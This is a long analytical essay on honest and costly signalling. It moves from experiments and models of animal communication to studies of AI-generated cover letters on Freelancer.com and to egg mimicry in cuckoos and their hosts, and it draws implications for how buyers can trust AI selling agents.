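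Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested these predictions on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a sender whom the computer had labeled high- or low-quality chose one of two symbols. A receiver saw the symbol and decided whether to grant the sender a 1,200-forint reward. The receiver earned the same amount for granting it to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one. The experimenters varied how much more one symbol cost than the other. In one condition, that symbol cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more and high-quality senders 200 more. In another it cost both 1,500 more, and in a third the two symbols cost the same. Separately, they varied whether a high-quality sender paid 100 forints for the stronger symbol, paid nothing or received 100.

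| What varied | Condition | Honest signals |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the stronger symbol | Higher for low-quality senders | 71% |
| | Equally high for both | 56% |
| | None | 49% |
| What high-quality senders paid for it | 100 forints | 60% |
| | Nothing | 57% |
| | They received 100 forints | 59% |

The difference in cost between types had a large effect, but the cost to honest senders had no significant effect. Players also remained far from the separating equilibrium. Even in the best condition, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time. About a third of high-quality senders still avoided the stronger symbol in the last rounds, and receivers rewarded more than a third of the senders who chose the weaker one. Each game lasted only twenty rounds, which may have been too few for players to reach the equilibrium.

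Costly signaling still has defenders. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues reject the idea that the handicap hypothesis is logically invalid, an impression they think recent criticism has given outsiders. Bergstrom also co-wrote the 2001 paper on honest signals that cost nothing, so the two positions are closer than they sound. Both require lying to cost more than it gains. The disagreement is about whether "handicap" is a good name for this, and partly about which costs count. Searcy and Nowicki, for example, do not count a signal as costly if the punishment of liars keeps it honest. Fraser (2012) argues that such signals should count. For AI agents, counting punishment is more useful, because punishment changes a liar's payoff just as a production cost does.

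Some models still predict that honest senders will bear a cost. If a chick's begging calls attract predators, the danger is the same whether or not the chick is hungry, so begging cannot be dangerous only for liars. Lachmann and colleagues accept that honest begging would be costly in this case. *One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) finds that the prediction fails once the cost of begging can vary with the chick's condition.

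Animal studies provide evidence that honest signals need not be wasteful, but less evidence about the cost of lying. Penn and Számadó list studies that contradict the view that signals are very costly to produce, including work on the peacock's train by Askew and by Thavarajah and colleagues. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998), in *Signaling among relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, note evidence that begging takes little energy, though at least one study has found that it raises the risk from predators. These measurements count against Zahavi's claim that honest signals must be costly, but they don't test the condition derived from Spence, which concerns what a weak peacock would lose by growing a long train. Lachmann and colleagues point out that testing this condition requires an experimenter to alter the signal and see what happens to the sender.

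### When faking is cheap but not free

Suppose receivers in the earlier example ask for only two units of the signal. The signal now costs high types 2 and low types 4. Trust is still worth 10, so low types gain by faking. Suppose also that a third of senders are high types, and a receiver gains 1 by trusting a high type and loses 1 by trusting a low type.

The result is a partly honest equilibrium, like the one in the mating example from *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. Some low types fake the signal, and receivers trust only some of the signals they see. For low types to be indifferent between faking and staying silent, receivers must trust a signal with probability *t*, where 10*t* = 4, so they trust 40% of signals. For receivers to be indifferent between trusting a signal and not, half of the signals must be true. There are twice as many low types as high types, so low types must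 fake the signal half the time. Among six senders, two high types and two of the four low types signal, and receivers never trust the two who stay silent.

The share of low types who lie depends on how common high types are and on what receivers gain or lose by trusting, not on what lying costs. If the cost of faking falls from 4 to 1, low types still fake half the time, but receivers trust only 10% of signals instead of 40%. This harms honest senders. When faking costs 4, a high type expects 10 × 0.4 − 2 = 2. In general, its expected payoff is the low type's cost minus its own. If the two costs become equal, it earns nothing by signaling, however good it is.

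Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger argued in 2013 that equilibria of this kind could explain why animals often communicate with low-cost signals. Biologists usually illustrate these equilibria with the Sir Philip Sidney game. A parent has food, and its chick, either needy or healthy, can beg for it or stay quiet. Kane and Zollman (2015) give the payoffs in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*. Without the food, a needy chick loses *a* and a healthy one loses *b*. The parent loses *d* if it gives up the food, and either chick loses *c* if it begs. Because parent and chick are related, each also adds a fraction *k* of the other's payoff to its own.

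With *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.4, *d* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.5, the food is worth 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 to a needy chick and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to a healthy one. Because the needy chick gains more, a begging cost between 0.25 and 0.65 keeps the signal honest even if it is the same for both chicks. If the cost is only 0.1 and a third of chicks are needy, healthy chicks beg half the time and parents feed 40% of the chicks that beg, as in the example above.

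Partial honesty may also be easier to reach than full honesty. Kane and Zollman simulated 1,000 random versions of the game in which begging was costly enough for full honesty, each from 1,000 random starting populations. In each generation, strategies that did better than average became more common. In almost half of the versions, full honesty evolved from very few of the starting populations. It evolved significantly less often than partial honesty in a matching set of games with less costly begging. When chicks had both a high-cost and a low-cost signal, most versions of the game were more likely to end in partial honesty with the low-cost signal. Partial honesty became unlikely only when that signal cost almost nothing.

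Wagner finds much the same in Spence's game, whether players imitate others who are doing well or work out the best reply to what everyone is currently doing. These two rules roughly correspond to customers switching to successful agents and to agents reasoning about the market, so the result is likely to be relevant to both. Perfect communication was fairly unlikely under either rule. Under imitation, the population circles the partly honest equilibrium without settling there. Lying spreads until trust falls, lying then becomes unprofitable and declines, and trust recovers. A single measurement could therefore make a market look much more or much less honest than it is on average.

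These simulations contain no mutation or chance events and allow only a few discrete signals. Nobody has clearly identified such an equilibrium in the wild. Hugh Drummond, who studies blue-footed boobies, told Quanta Magazine that parents sometimes ignore an intensely begging chick for up to twenty minutes before feeding it. The delay looks like partial trust, but the parents may be waiting until the food is digested enough to regurgitate.

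### Costs an AI sender can face

A male sparrow's black bib shows other sparrows how well he can fight, and it costs him little to grow. Lachmann and colleagues explain why sparrows can use a low-cost signal when peacocks apparently cannot. A sparrow that doubts a rival's bib can move closer or start a fight, and sparrows attack males whose bibs exaggerate their ability. A peahen cannot test a male's genes before mating or punish him if their offspring turn out weak, so the cost of lying has to come from the peacock's train itself. Lachmann and colleagues predict that senders will rely on costly signals mainly when interests conflict and receivers cannot verify the claim.

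They also argue that production costs cannot keep language honest. Someone might ask a relative for food using only the words "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". To deter a person who needs one goat from asking for two, the word "two" would have to be costly to say, and it would then be too costly for anyone who wanted two apples. Listeners can solve this by attaching a cost to the whole claim. For example, a buyer may sue a car dealer who says a car gets 30 miles per gallon when it gets 20, but is unlikely to sue one who says it gets 10. AI agents mostly communicate in sentences, so the cost of a false "thirty hours" has to come from something other than writing it. Four kinds of cost are possible.

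| Cost | What the sender gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Effort or money spent on making the signal | A coding agent solves sample problems to win a contract |
| Commitment | Something staked in advance | A merchant deposits money that the buyer receives if the battery falls short |
| Exposure | Information it could have kept private | A selling agent opens its sales and returns records |
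| Punishment | What receivers take away after they discover a lie | Buyers stop dealing with the merchant |

For each of these, it matters whether the difference between honest and dishonest senders persists when agents are easy to copy and computing power is cheap.

**Production.** Suppose a strong coding agent spends 1 on each sample problem, a weak one spends 2 because it needs more attempts, and the contract is worth 10. A test of six problems separates them. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, six problems cost 0.6 and 1.2, and both agents take the test. The client can restore the separation by asking for between 50 and 100 problems, provided it can afford to grade them. Cheaper computing thus raises the level the client has to require, but leaves the ratio between the two agents' costs intact. Copying can remove the ratio. If the weak agent's owner can get the strong agent's answers,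 or run a copy of it during the test, both bidders pay the same and no number of problems separates them. (An owner who also uses the copy for the contract has not deceived anyone, because the client gets the quality it paid for. The deception lies in switching to a cheaper model afterward.)

Production costs also have to depend on the quality that the receiver cares about. A merchant's computing budget has little to do with its headphones' battery life, so an elaborate sales pitch is weak evidence of it. Where effort once distinguished senders, as with cover letters, language models can make the signal easy for everyone to produce. Lachmann and colleagues describe a similar tendency in animals, in which senders evolve ways to produce the same signal at lower cost, which can eventually make it unreliable.

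**Commitment.** A deposit can discourage lying at little cost to an honest merchant, who gets it back, while a dishonest one may lose it. If a false battery claim gains the merchant 10 and has an even chance of being discovered, a deposit of more than 20 makes lying unprofitable. The honest merchant's only cost is having its money tied up. Computing power does not change this, since a faster agent has no more money to stake. But if a thousand copies of an agent share one deposit and each makes a false claim, they could gain 10,000 and lose only 20, so each claim needs its own deposit. Deposits also require someone to hold the money and judge the claim, and they are of little use when the truth never comes out.

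**Exposure.** Some signals only make the sender easier to inspect. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of stripes that emphasize an animal's body size. The stripes' only disadvantage is the information they reveal, which hurts small animals but not large ones. Similarly, a merchant with few returns loses little by opening its records, while one with many returns loses sales. Copying is a serious problem because an owner can show the buyer one agent, with clean instructions and an honest history, and use another to make the sale. The buyer therefore needs proof that it is dealing with the agent it inspected. Cheap computing makes false records easier to generate and genuine ones easier to check.

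Punishment by receivers does not erode the way production costs do. Senders have reason to make their signals cheaper, but they do not control the penalty, and receivers have little reason to reduce it. However, receivers can punish honest senders by mistake. If buyers wrongly punish 5% of honest claims, and each punishment costs the merchant 20, an honest merchant loses an average of 1 per claim. Computing power may also help a dishonest seller avoid detection, for instance by letting the seller test many false claims on a copy of the buying agent and use only those the copy accepts.

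Whether copying weakens punishment depends on what buyers can recognize. If they know an agent only by its account name, its owner can delete it after a lie and start an identical one, so the penalty is no more than the price of a new account. If they can link all the copies to one owner, a single exposed lie may cost that owner the sales of every copy. The penalty also has to affect whoever decides which agents keep running. Lost sales do this when the owner notices them and changes the agent, but a bad rating does not if the owner never looks at it and it isn't used in the agent's training.

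## Costly signals that language models have made cheap

Cover letters are the best-measured example of a signal that has become much easier to produce. A letter tailored to a particular job used to take time to write, which was worthwhile mainly for applicants who could do the job well. A language model can now write one in seconds. Two teams of economists have measured how this changed hiring on Freelancer.com, a website where freelancers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal.

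### What a tailored letter used to show

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications submitted between January 2021 and July 2024 for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on a job post and her application. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that time averaged a minute and a half.

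To measure tailoring, they had a language model grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had evidently read the post and understood the task. The five questions about the specific job counted double, and a proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same worker scored zero on them. Total scores ran from 0 to 18.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored had the same advantage as a bid $26 lower. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote more tailored ones, even when Galdin and Silbert compared only proposals by the same worker. Hired workers who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Good grammar and a list of relevant skills carried no significant premium. A worker can paste these into every application, so they don't indicate how much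 effort she put into this one.

Having to spend a minute and a half may have been enough to keep weak applicants honest, because they could expect to gain very little from each application. Jobs drew about 29 applications each, so most applications failed.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Bid reduction worth as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
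| Bid reduction worth as much as a one standard deviation better reputation score | $28 | $46 |
| Change in the chance of five-star completion per point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a button that drafts a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 for tailoring on average, and those that took longer scored lower. Among proposals written without it, effort still correlated with tailoring, though somewhat less strongly when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same worker.

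Scores varied more than before, so employers did not come to value tailoring less because the letters had begun to look alike. They could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer helped them predict who would do the job well. That finding rests on only 1,659 hired workers, and those hired despite a poor letter probably had some other strength, which would hide part of any remaining link between tailoring and performance. Employers were still paying about $15 for tailoring, so they may not have fully adjusted.

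### The launch of a writing tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the button's launch more closely, using 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months of 2023. Employers could not see who used the button, and only workers on certain paid plans had it. The researchers could therefore make a difference-in-differences comparison, subtracting the change among workers without access from the change among workers with it to remove anything that affected both groups equally.

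Cui and colleagues measured tailoring as the overlap in distinctive words between a letter and the job post. Access to the button raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by about 1.3. (OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so these estimates depend on the assumption that GPT-4's effect had leveled off by then.) Workers who had previously written generic letters improved the most, which narrowed the gap between weak and strong writers. Access may also have increased callbacks (private chats opened by an employer) by about 5%, but this result did not hold up under further checks.

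The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch. Unlike the estimate of the effect on tailoring, this figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so GPT-4 and other changes that spring may account for part of the drop. But the full decline since language models appeared may be larger, because ChatGPT was already available in the "before" period.

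Employers seem to have become more skeptical of letters in general. The correlation fell by 70% for letters written with the button, but it also fell by 36% for the rest. It fell by about half among employers who had hired on the site before, and by just over a quarter among those who had not. Both studies use the same platform, so the second is not an independent replication, although its measure of tailoring is quite different.

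### Misleading without lying

A letter in this market can be deceptive even if nobody intends to deceive. A competent programmer with weak English might use the button to save time. The draft draws on her real profile and the real job post, so every sentence may be true. An employer may still infer that she studied the post carefully, when she spent ten seconds on it. If he hires her for that reason, the letter is deceptive in the functional sense.

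The tool also harms people who don't use it. A worker who spends two minutes on her own letter gets less credit for it than she used to, because employers cannot tell it from a generated one, so she has less reason to spend the two minutes. This can happen without any applicant planning or noticing it.

Writing assistance does not always have this effect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a field experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which job seekers got writing help from software that did not generate text. The help raised their hires and wages, and employers showed no sign of being less satisfied. Clearer writing makes an applicant's qualifications easier to see, and if employers were not treating the writing as proof of effort, they lost nothing when writing well became easier. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites experiments by Cowgill and colleagues in which AI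 improved evaluation in some cases and impaired it in others, depending on how it changed the signals of applicants with different expertise.

### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert also estimated who would be hired if letters conveyed nothing. They built a model of the market before ChatGPT, in which abler workers find it easier to put effort into a letter. From each worker's bid and effort, they inferred her ability and what the job would cost her. They then simulated the same market with uninformative letters that took no effort to write, so employers could judge workers only by price and visible characteristics such as reputation and country.

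In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to have somewhat higher costs, so they lose out when competition shifts to price. The drop in hiring is largest, at 24%, for workers who are both able and expensive. Wages fall by 5%, workers' total surplus by 4%, and total surplus by only 1%. Employers come out slightly ahead because lower wages make up for weaker hires.

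These are counterfactual estimates based entirely on data from before language models. The simulation is also more extreme than the real market, where tailoring kept some of its value and employers could introduce new tests.

The changes Galdin and Silbert observed after ChatGPT's release are hard to compare with the simulation. The average winning bid fell by about 5%, as the simulation predicts, but so did bids in general. The share of jobs that went to the lowest bidder fell from 24% to 16%, which seems to contradict a shift toward hiring on price. But applications per job had also more than doubled, which by itself makes any one bidder less likely to win.

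Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. These results can be reconciled with the simulation, in which the hiring rate falls by only 1.5% and the main effect is on which workers get the jobs. Cui and colleagues' totals would not show that effect. The stable completion rate is still mildly reassuring, because a large shift toward weaker workers would probably have lowered it.

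They attribute this to employers moving to other signals. After the button's launch, employers gave workers' reputation scores 22% more weight in callbacks, though the weight in final offers did not change significantly. Galdin and Silbert also found that employers came to value reputation more. This probably does not make up for the lost information, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability.

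That figure needs careful reading because "ability" in the model means whatever a worker's effort on a proposal could reveal, and the model groups workers fairly coarsely by reputation, country and time of arrival. Reputation might indicate other qualities that matter to an employer, such as reliability, and it did predict five-star completion both before and after ChatGPT. Work history is therefore a useful signal, but it probably conveys different information from the letter it replaces, and it cannot show whether a worker has understood a particular job.

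A work history also cannot help people who don't have one. After ChatGPT's release, 84% of the workers who applied had never been hired on the site, up from 71%. A tailored letter had been one of the few ways a talented newcomer could stand out. Cui and colleagues warn that first-time job seekers and college applicants may have even fewer alternatives.

### Why employers cannot simply ask for more

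In the earlier two-type example, where trust is worth 10, cutting the cost of each unit of the signal to a tenth (0.1 for a high type and 0.2 for a low type) raises the level needed for separation from between 5 and 10 to between 50 and 100. A client can set a coding agent that many sample problems, but a letter can't be tailored any further once it has addressed every detail of the job post, and the average post in Galdin and Silbert's early data was 93 words long.

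Suppose a perfect letter shows ten units. It now costs a high type 1 and a low type 2, so both gain by sending it if employers trust it. If a third of applicants are high types, as before, low types again send the signal half the time, and employers trust only one letter in five. A high type who used to send six units and keep 4 after costs now expects 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1, so she is worse off even though the tool cut her writing costs from 6 to 1.

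This assumes that the tool cuts both types' costs by the same proportion. If it helps low types more, as the Freelancer.com button helped weak writers, separation becomes harder still. With unit costs of 0.1 and 0.12, the required level is above 83, and a high type has to spend more than 8.3 to prove herself, compared with just over 5 before the tool existed, even though each unit is much cheaper.

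Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, reaches this conclusion in a more general model. When imitation gets easier, stronger applicants have to produce more to distinguish themselves, and the extra work can outweigh what the tool saves them. Companies that sell the tools can profit from this by improving a tool for weaker applicants, which can lead stronger ones to buy more assistance.

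Vaccari's model includes a second signal that AI cannot easily substitute for, such as a supervised work trial. He assumes that strong applicants have a larger cost advantage in this signal than in writing. Suppose an hour of supervised work costs a high type 1 and a low type 3. Four hours would cost a low type 12, more than trust is worth, so employers would not need letters. If employers could supervise each applicant for only three hours, the work would cost a low type 9, and a letter of slightly more than five units would raise the total above the value of trust. With two hours, even a perfect letter would raise the low type's total cost to only 8, so separation would fail.

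Employers can therefore make up for the information lost from application letters if they have enough time to watch people work. But in Vaccari's model, raising the minimum level of supervision can leave employers less informed, because a monopoly seller of AI assistance may respond by selling to weak applicants instead of strong ones.

### What employers and reviewers use instead

Employers outside Freelancer.com seem to be moving toward Vaccari's second signal. *AI Is Changing What Employers Look For In Job Candidates* (Michelle, 2026) reports that more companies are shifting away from traditional résumés, and *Employers favour skills tests over resumes amid hiring 'confidence crisis'* (Tilo, 2026) reports that employers prefer skills tests. Tilo also notes that more than half of hiring professionals are not fully confident that their screening finds the best candidates. Both are trade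 reports of what employers say they do, which is weaker evidence than Freelancer.com's records of actual decisions.

A skills test is harder to fake only if the employer knows who is taking it. An applicant can give a take-home assignment to a language model as easily as a cover letter. Remote interviews are better but still vulnerable. Gulf News' *AI makes remote interviews easier for job seekers, but harder for employers* cites a Gartner survey in which about 13% of respondents admitted to using chatbots during interviews. The true share may well be higher, since people have reason to hide it. One manager hired a grant writer after a strong virtual interview and concluded within weeks that he lacked the skills he had seemed to have. She suspected that a chatbot had supplied his answers.

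Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports that some employers are using AI to interview applicants. This makes interviews cheaper to hold but does not by itself stop applicants from using AI too.

Meeting in person closes most of these gaps. According to Gulf News, Google has added face-to-face rounds for software engineers, and L'Oréal requires at least one in-person interview. Realtid's *Avslöjat*, a Swedish news report, describes paid work trials lasting several weeks at Gumroad, an online sales platform. A person who has to write code in front of an interviewer cannot send a better programmer's answers, and over several weeks of work, an inflated claim is likely to come out. (A human applicant also cannot be swapped for someone else after the interview as easily as an AI agent can.)

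The drawback is expense. Gulf News cites an average hiring cost of $5,475 for non-executive jobs. An employer spending that much can afford to meet its finalists, but one with sixty applicants for a $140 coding job can't. Even large employers usually need a cheap way to choose whom to meet, and an able applicant who fails at that stage never takes the harder test.

Records of past work are an easy alternative. Realtid mentions the startup Vamo, which finds developers by analyzing their projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These records used to be informative. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites research in which rank earned in open-source projects was associated with wages up to 18% higher, but it points out that generative AI makes impressive records easier to produce. A rating from a past employer is probably harder to fake than a folder of code, since someone else has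 to supply it.

Having a language model read the letters doesn't restore the information employers have lost. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), eleven models each wrote a letter for each of 500 candidates, and nine of those models then scored the letters. The evaluators consistently preferred some writers to others and were biased toward their own letters. An applicant could therefore gain by choosing the right model, a choice unrelated to her ability to do the job.

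Universities face a similar problem with written work. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) cites a field experiment at a UK university in which AI-written exam answers almost always went undetected and outscored real students' answers. Replacing admissions essays with grades would therefore help only if someone supervised the graded work.

In scientific publishing, complex prose once suggested that an author had mastered a difficult subject, but a language model can supply it for a weak paper too, and it may now indicate lower quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how complex the writing was in manuscripts from three online archives, and used later publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a language model, but with a lower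 chance among papers written with one.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that a model's help with writing is not simply a marker of lower quality. A reviewer who wanted to use complexity as a signal would therefore have to know whether a model had helped, but Cui and colleagues describe current detection tools as unreliable.

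## Mimicry, brood parasites and arms races

Tailored letters lost much of their value on Freelancer.com once weak applicants could produce them too, and animal warning signals can lose value in the same way. A bird stung by a wasp tends to avoid black-and-yellow insects, so a harmless fly with the same stripes gains protection without making venom. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, after the naturalist Henry Walter Bates.

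### Why mimicry limits itself

Suppose a bird gains one meal by eating a fly, while a sting harms it as much as losing four meals. If it cannot tell flies from wasps, it benefits from attacking striped insects only when more than four in five of them are flies. The stripes protect both species below that share, but once flies exceed it, birds do better to attack anything striped, and the wasps lose their protection too. No single fly would benefit from giving up its stripes to preserve the signal, because one fly makes almost no difference to what birds do.

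The advantage of mimicry shrinks as mimics become more common. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* explains that a species can settle at a stable mixture of mimics and non-mimics once both do equally well. According to *HOW SIGNALING GAMES EXPLAIN MIMICRY AT MANY LEVELS*, too many mimics can also make a signal so unreliable that predators do better to evolve finer discrimination than to keep relying on it.

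*Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?* reports a field count of 1,405 butterflies with honest warning colors and only 61 mimics, a ratio of about 23 to 1. This fits this account, but the mimics may be rare for other reasons, such as a shortage of food plants.

*Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* challenges the view that the ratio determines protection, using a simulation in which protection depends on the number of dangerous prey and extra mimics often do them no harm. Experiments that seem to show otherwise kept the total number of prey constant, so each added mimic replaced a dangerous animal. Both accounts predict that protection will fall in that case. Their predictions differ only when mimics are added and the number of dangerous prey stays the same.

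Mimics may not need to be accurate. *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* cites evidence that predators generalize more broadly, and forage more cautiously, when they live among many kinds of prey. Likewise, a merchant copying the look of a trusted seller's listings may need only a rough resemblance if buyers are in a hurry.

### When a host should reject an egg

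Brood parasites are birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. A common cuckoo replaces one egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, with its own. The cuckoo chick hatches first and pushes everything else out of the nest, and the hosts then feed it for about five weeks (Davies, 1999, *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*). The egg's appearance is the signal, the cuckoo is the sender, and the host is the receiver.

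A host that threw out every slightly odd-looking egg would lose some of its own. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* points out that reed warblers are especially prone to this mistake because the eggs within a clutch vary.

Let *q* be the chance that a nest contains a foreign egg, *d* the chance that the host picks out the right one, and *H* the number of its own eggs it saves by doing so. Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm when there is no foreign egg, and *V* the number of eggs that a false alarm costs. Trying to reject eggs pays only if

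*q* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *f* × *V*.

Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik estimated in 1996 what reed warblers gain and lose by rejecting eggs. A normal clutch has four eggs, and a clutch with a cuckoo egg has three of the warbler's own. A warbler that tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the right one 70% of the time, but cracks an average of half an egg of its own, leaving 2.5. The other 30% of the time it picks the wrong egg, and the cuckoo chick destroys the brood. They assumed that a warbler with no cuckoo egg makes mistakes equally often, losing 1.2 eggs each time.

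| | Accept every egg | Try to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo egg in the nest | 0 | 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 |
| No cuckoo egg | 4 | 4 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 3.64 |

Rejection is therefore the better strategy if 1.75*q* > 0.36(1 − *q*), that is, when cuckoos lay in more than about 17% of nests. Davies gives the threshold as 19%, apparently because he first rounds 3.64 to 3.6.

Better mimicry raises this threshold. If the warblers made mistakes half the time instead of 30% of the time, rejection would benefit them only above about 32%. Better mimicry therefore helps the cuckoo in two ways, because hosts that check miss more of its eggs and more hosts do better not to check at all.

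The observed behavior roughly fits. Cuckoos laid in 22% of reed warbler nests at Davies' study sites in 1985, 9% in 1986, and about 6% across Britain. The warblers rejected 3% of well-matched artificial eggs and 19% of real cuckoo eggs, but they rejected 56% of the artificial eggs when experimenters put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. At a base rate of 6%, a cue raises the risk above 17% if it is a little over three times as common at nests with a cuckoo egg as at other nests. Seeing a cuckoo might well be such a cue, although cuckoos sometimes visit nests only to inspect them.

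Hosts also adjust their defenses over longer periods. By 1995–1997, cuckoos were laying in only 2 to 6% of nests at Wicken Fen, the main study site, and the share of nests where warblers rejected poorly matched eggs had fallen from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change, so individual warblers were probably responding to the risk. The University of Cambridge later reported that the warblers' defenses had continued to track the number of cuckoos. Most reed warblers breed for only one or two summers, so a bird that responds to a single false alarm can lose a large part of its lifetime's offspring.

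A buying agent that screens listings for false claims can use the same rule. If few claims are false and its test often confuses true and false claims, it does better to accept them all, so a rare liar may face no checks.

### From the nest to the egg

In an arms race, better deception selects for better detection, which in turn selects for better deception. Between cuckoos and their hosts, this begins before the egg is in the nest. Reed warblers rejected eggs that appeared before they had started laying, even when the eggs closely matched their own. They also rejected eggs added at dawn, when they lay their own, more often than eggs added in the afternoon. Cuckoos lay in the afternoon, after the host has begun its clutch, and spend less than ten seconds at the nest.

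Reed warblers attack cuckoos near their nests but mob hawks only from a safe distance, so a cuckoo might gain by looking like a hawk. This disguise does not always work. *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry* argues that such hosts probably make good foster parents. Their aggression protects the nest, including a parasitic chick, from predators, according to *How do parasites and predators choose their victim?* The hosts hardest to deceive can therefore be the most valuable to a parasite. Even so, Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos choose easier targets, preferring the nests of younger, less experienced fairy-wrens.

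Eggs provide good evidence that cuckoos and their hosts have evolved in response to each other. Common cuckoos in Europe lay at least fifteen types of egg, and each female tends to specialize in one host species. Where hosts reject odd eggs, cuckoos lay eggs that match the hosts' fairly well. Dunnocks don't reject odd eggs, and the cuckoos that use their nests lay pale brown, spotted eggs among the dunnocks' plain blue ones. Birds that cuckoos cannot use, because they nest in holes or feed their young on seeds, rarely reject odd eggs, which suggests that rejection evolved as a defense against cuckoos.

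### Egg signatures

A host can respond to parasite eggs that closely mimic its own by becoming more discriminating. It can also evolve eggs that look less like the parasite's, as *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* explains. In some species, every female lays eggs with her own color and pattern, which biologists call a signature. A parasite can then match some females' eggs but not all of them.

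Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) studied this defense against an almost perfect mimic in *When perfection isn't enough*. In southern Zambia, African cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of fork-tailed drongos. The eggs of both species range from white to reddish brown and from plain to heavily blotched. A statistical classifier that used color and pattern assigned only about two thirds of the eggs to the right species, compared with the half expected from guessing.

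The researchers replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with an egg from another drongo, choosing close matches where they could. The drongos rejected 76 of these eggs. The overall difference in pattern predicted their decisions better than any single feature did, so the drongos probably used whichever feature revealed a particular egg as foreign. The researchers used these results to build a model of rejection, which they applied to 1,000 random pairings of real cuckoo and drongo eggs. The model predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. The predicted rate was only 35.9% if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg.

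The 93.7% rate comes from a simulation and has not been observed in nests. The simulation relies on measurements of 28 cuckoo eggs, and differences in pattern explained only about 30% of the variation in the drongos' behavior. Lund and colleagues advise caution about the exact figures but expect the contrast between varied and uniform eggs to hold up, because both sides of the comparison use the same cuckoo population.

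If the estimate is right, drongos accept 1.26 eggs a year from a cuckoo that lays twenty. Because most drongo nests fail, that cuckoo would produce about one surviving chick every four years. African cuckoos are still fairly common, so a defense that stops most forgeries does not necessarily eliminate the forger. The cuckoos may live long enough to make up for their failures, or they may arrive from areas where drongos are easier to fool.

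Egg signatures work best when a female's eggs are similar to each other and different from other females' eggs. Hosts seem to struggle to achieve both. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (Caves, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) found that hosts improve one or the other. This is one reason to expect a trade-off between accepting foreign eggs and rejecting one's own.

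The zitting cisticola, a small African warbler, largely avoids this trade-off. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that cisticola eggs fall into six distinct types, such as blue with dark speckles or white with pale blotches. In the experiments, cisticolas rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs of a different type from their own and accepted 35 of 38 of the same type. Only one of the 90 hosts rejected one of its own eggs.

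Because few eggs fall between the types, a cisticola can tolerate small differences among its own eggs without accepting eggs of other types. If there are *n* equally common types, a parasitic egg of random type matches the host's with probability 1/*n*, or about 17% for six. Dixit and colleagues estimate that cisticolas accept 15.2% of real parasitic eggs, compared with 34.7% for the tawny-flanked prinia, whose eggs vary continuously. The study compared only four host species, so something else about cisticolas could explain part of the difference. The types also may not last. A female whose eggs fell between two types might escape parasites that copy only the common ones, so selection could favor her even if intermediate eggs eventually made the whole species easier to deceive.

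### Why hosts feed the chick

Even hosts that reject poorly matched eggs feed the cuckoo chick as it grows to six times their own weight. Arnon Lotem proposed in 1993 that learning to recognize chicks is riskier than learning to recognize eggs. A bird can learn what its own eggs look like because it sees them in the nest, usually without a cuckoo's egg among them. But a cuckoo chick destroys its nest-mates, leaving the host with only the cuckoo to learn from. A host whose first brood contained a cuckoo would learn that its young look like cuckoos and reject its own chicks for the rest of its life, so accepting every chick is safer. Any receiver that learns from examples has a similar problem if a deceiver controls the examples, as when a buying agent learns what honest listings look like from a site full of false ones.

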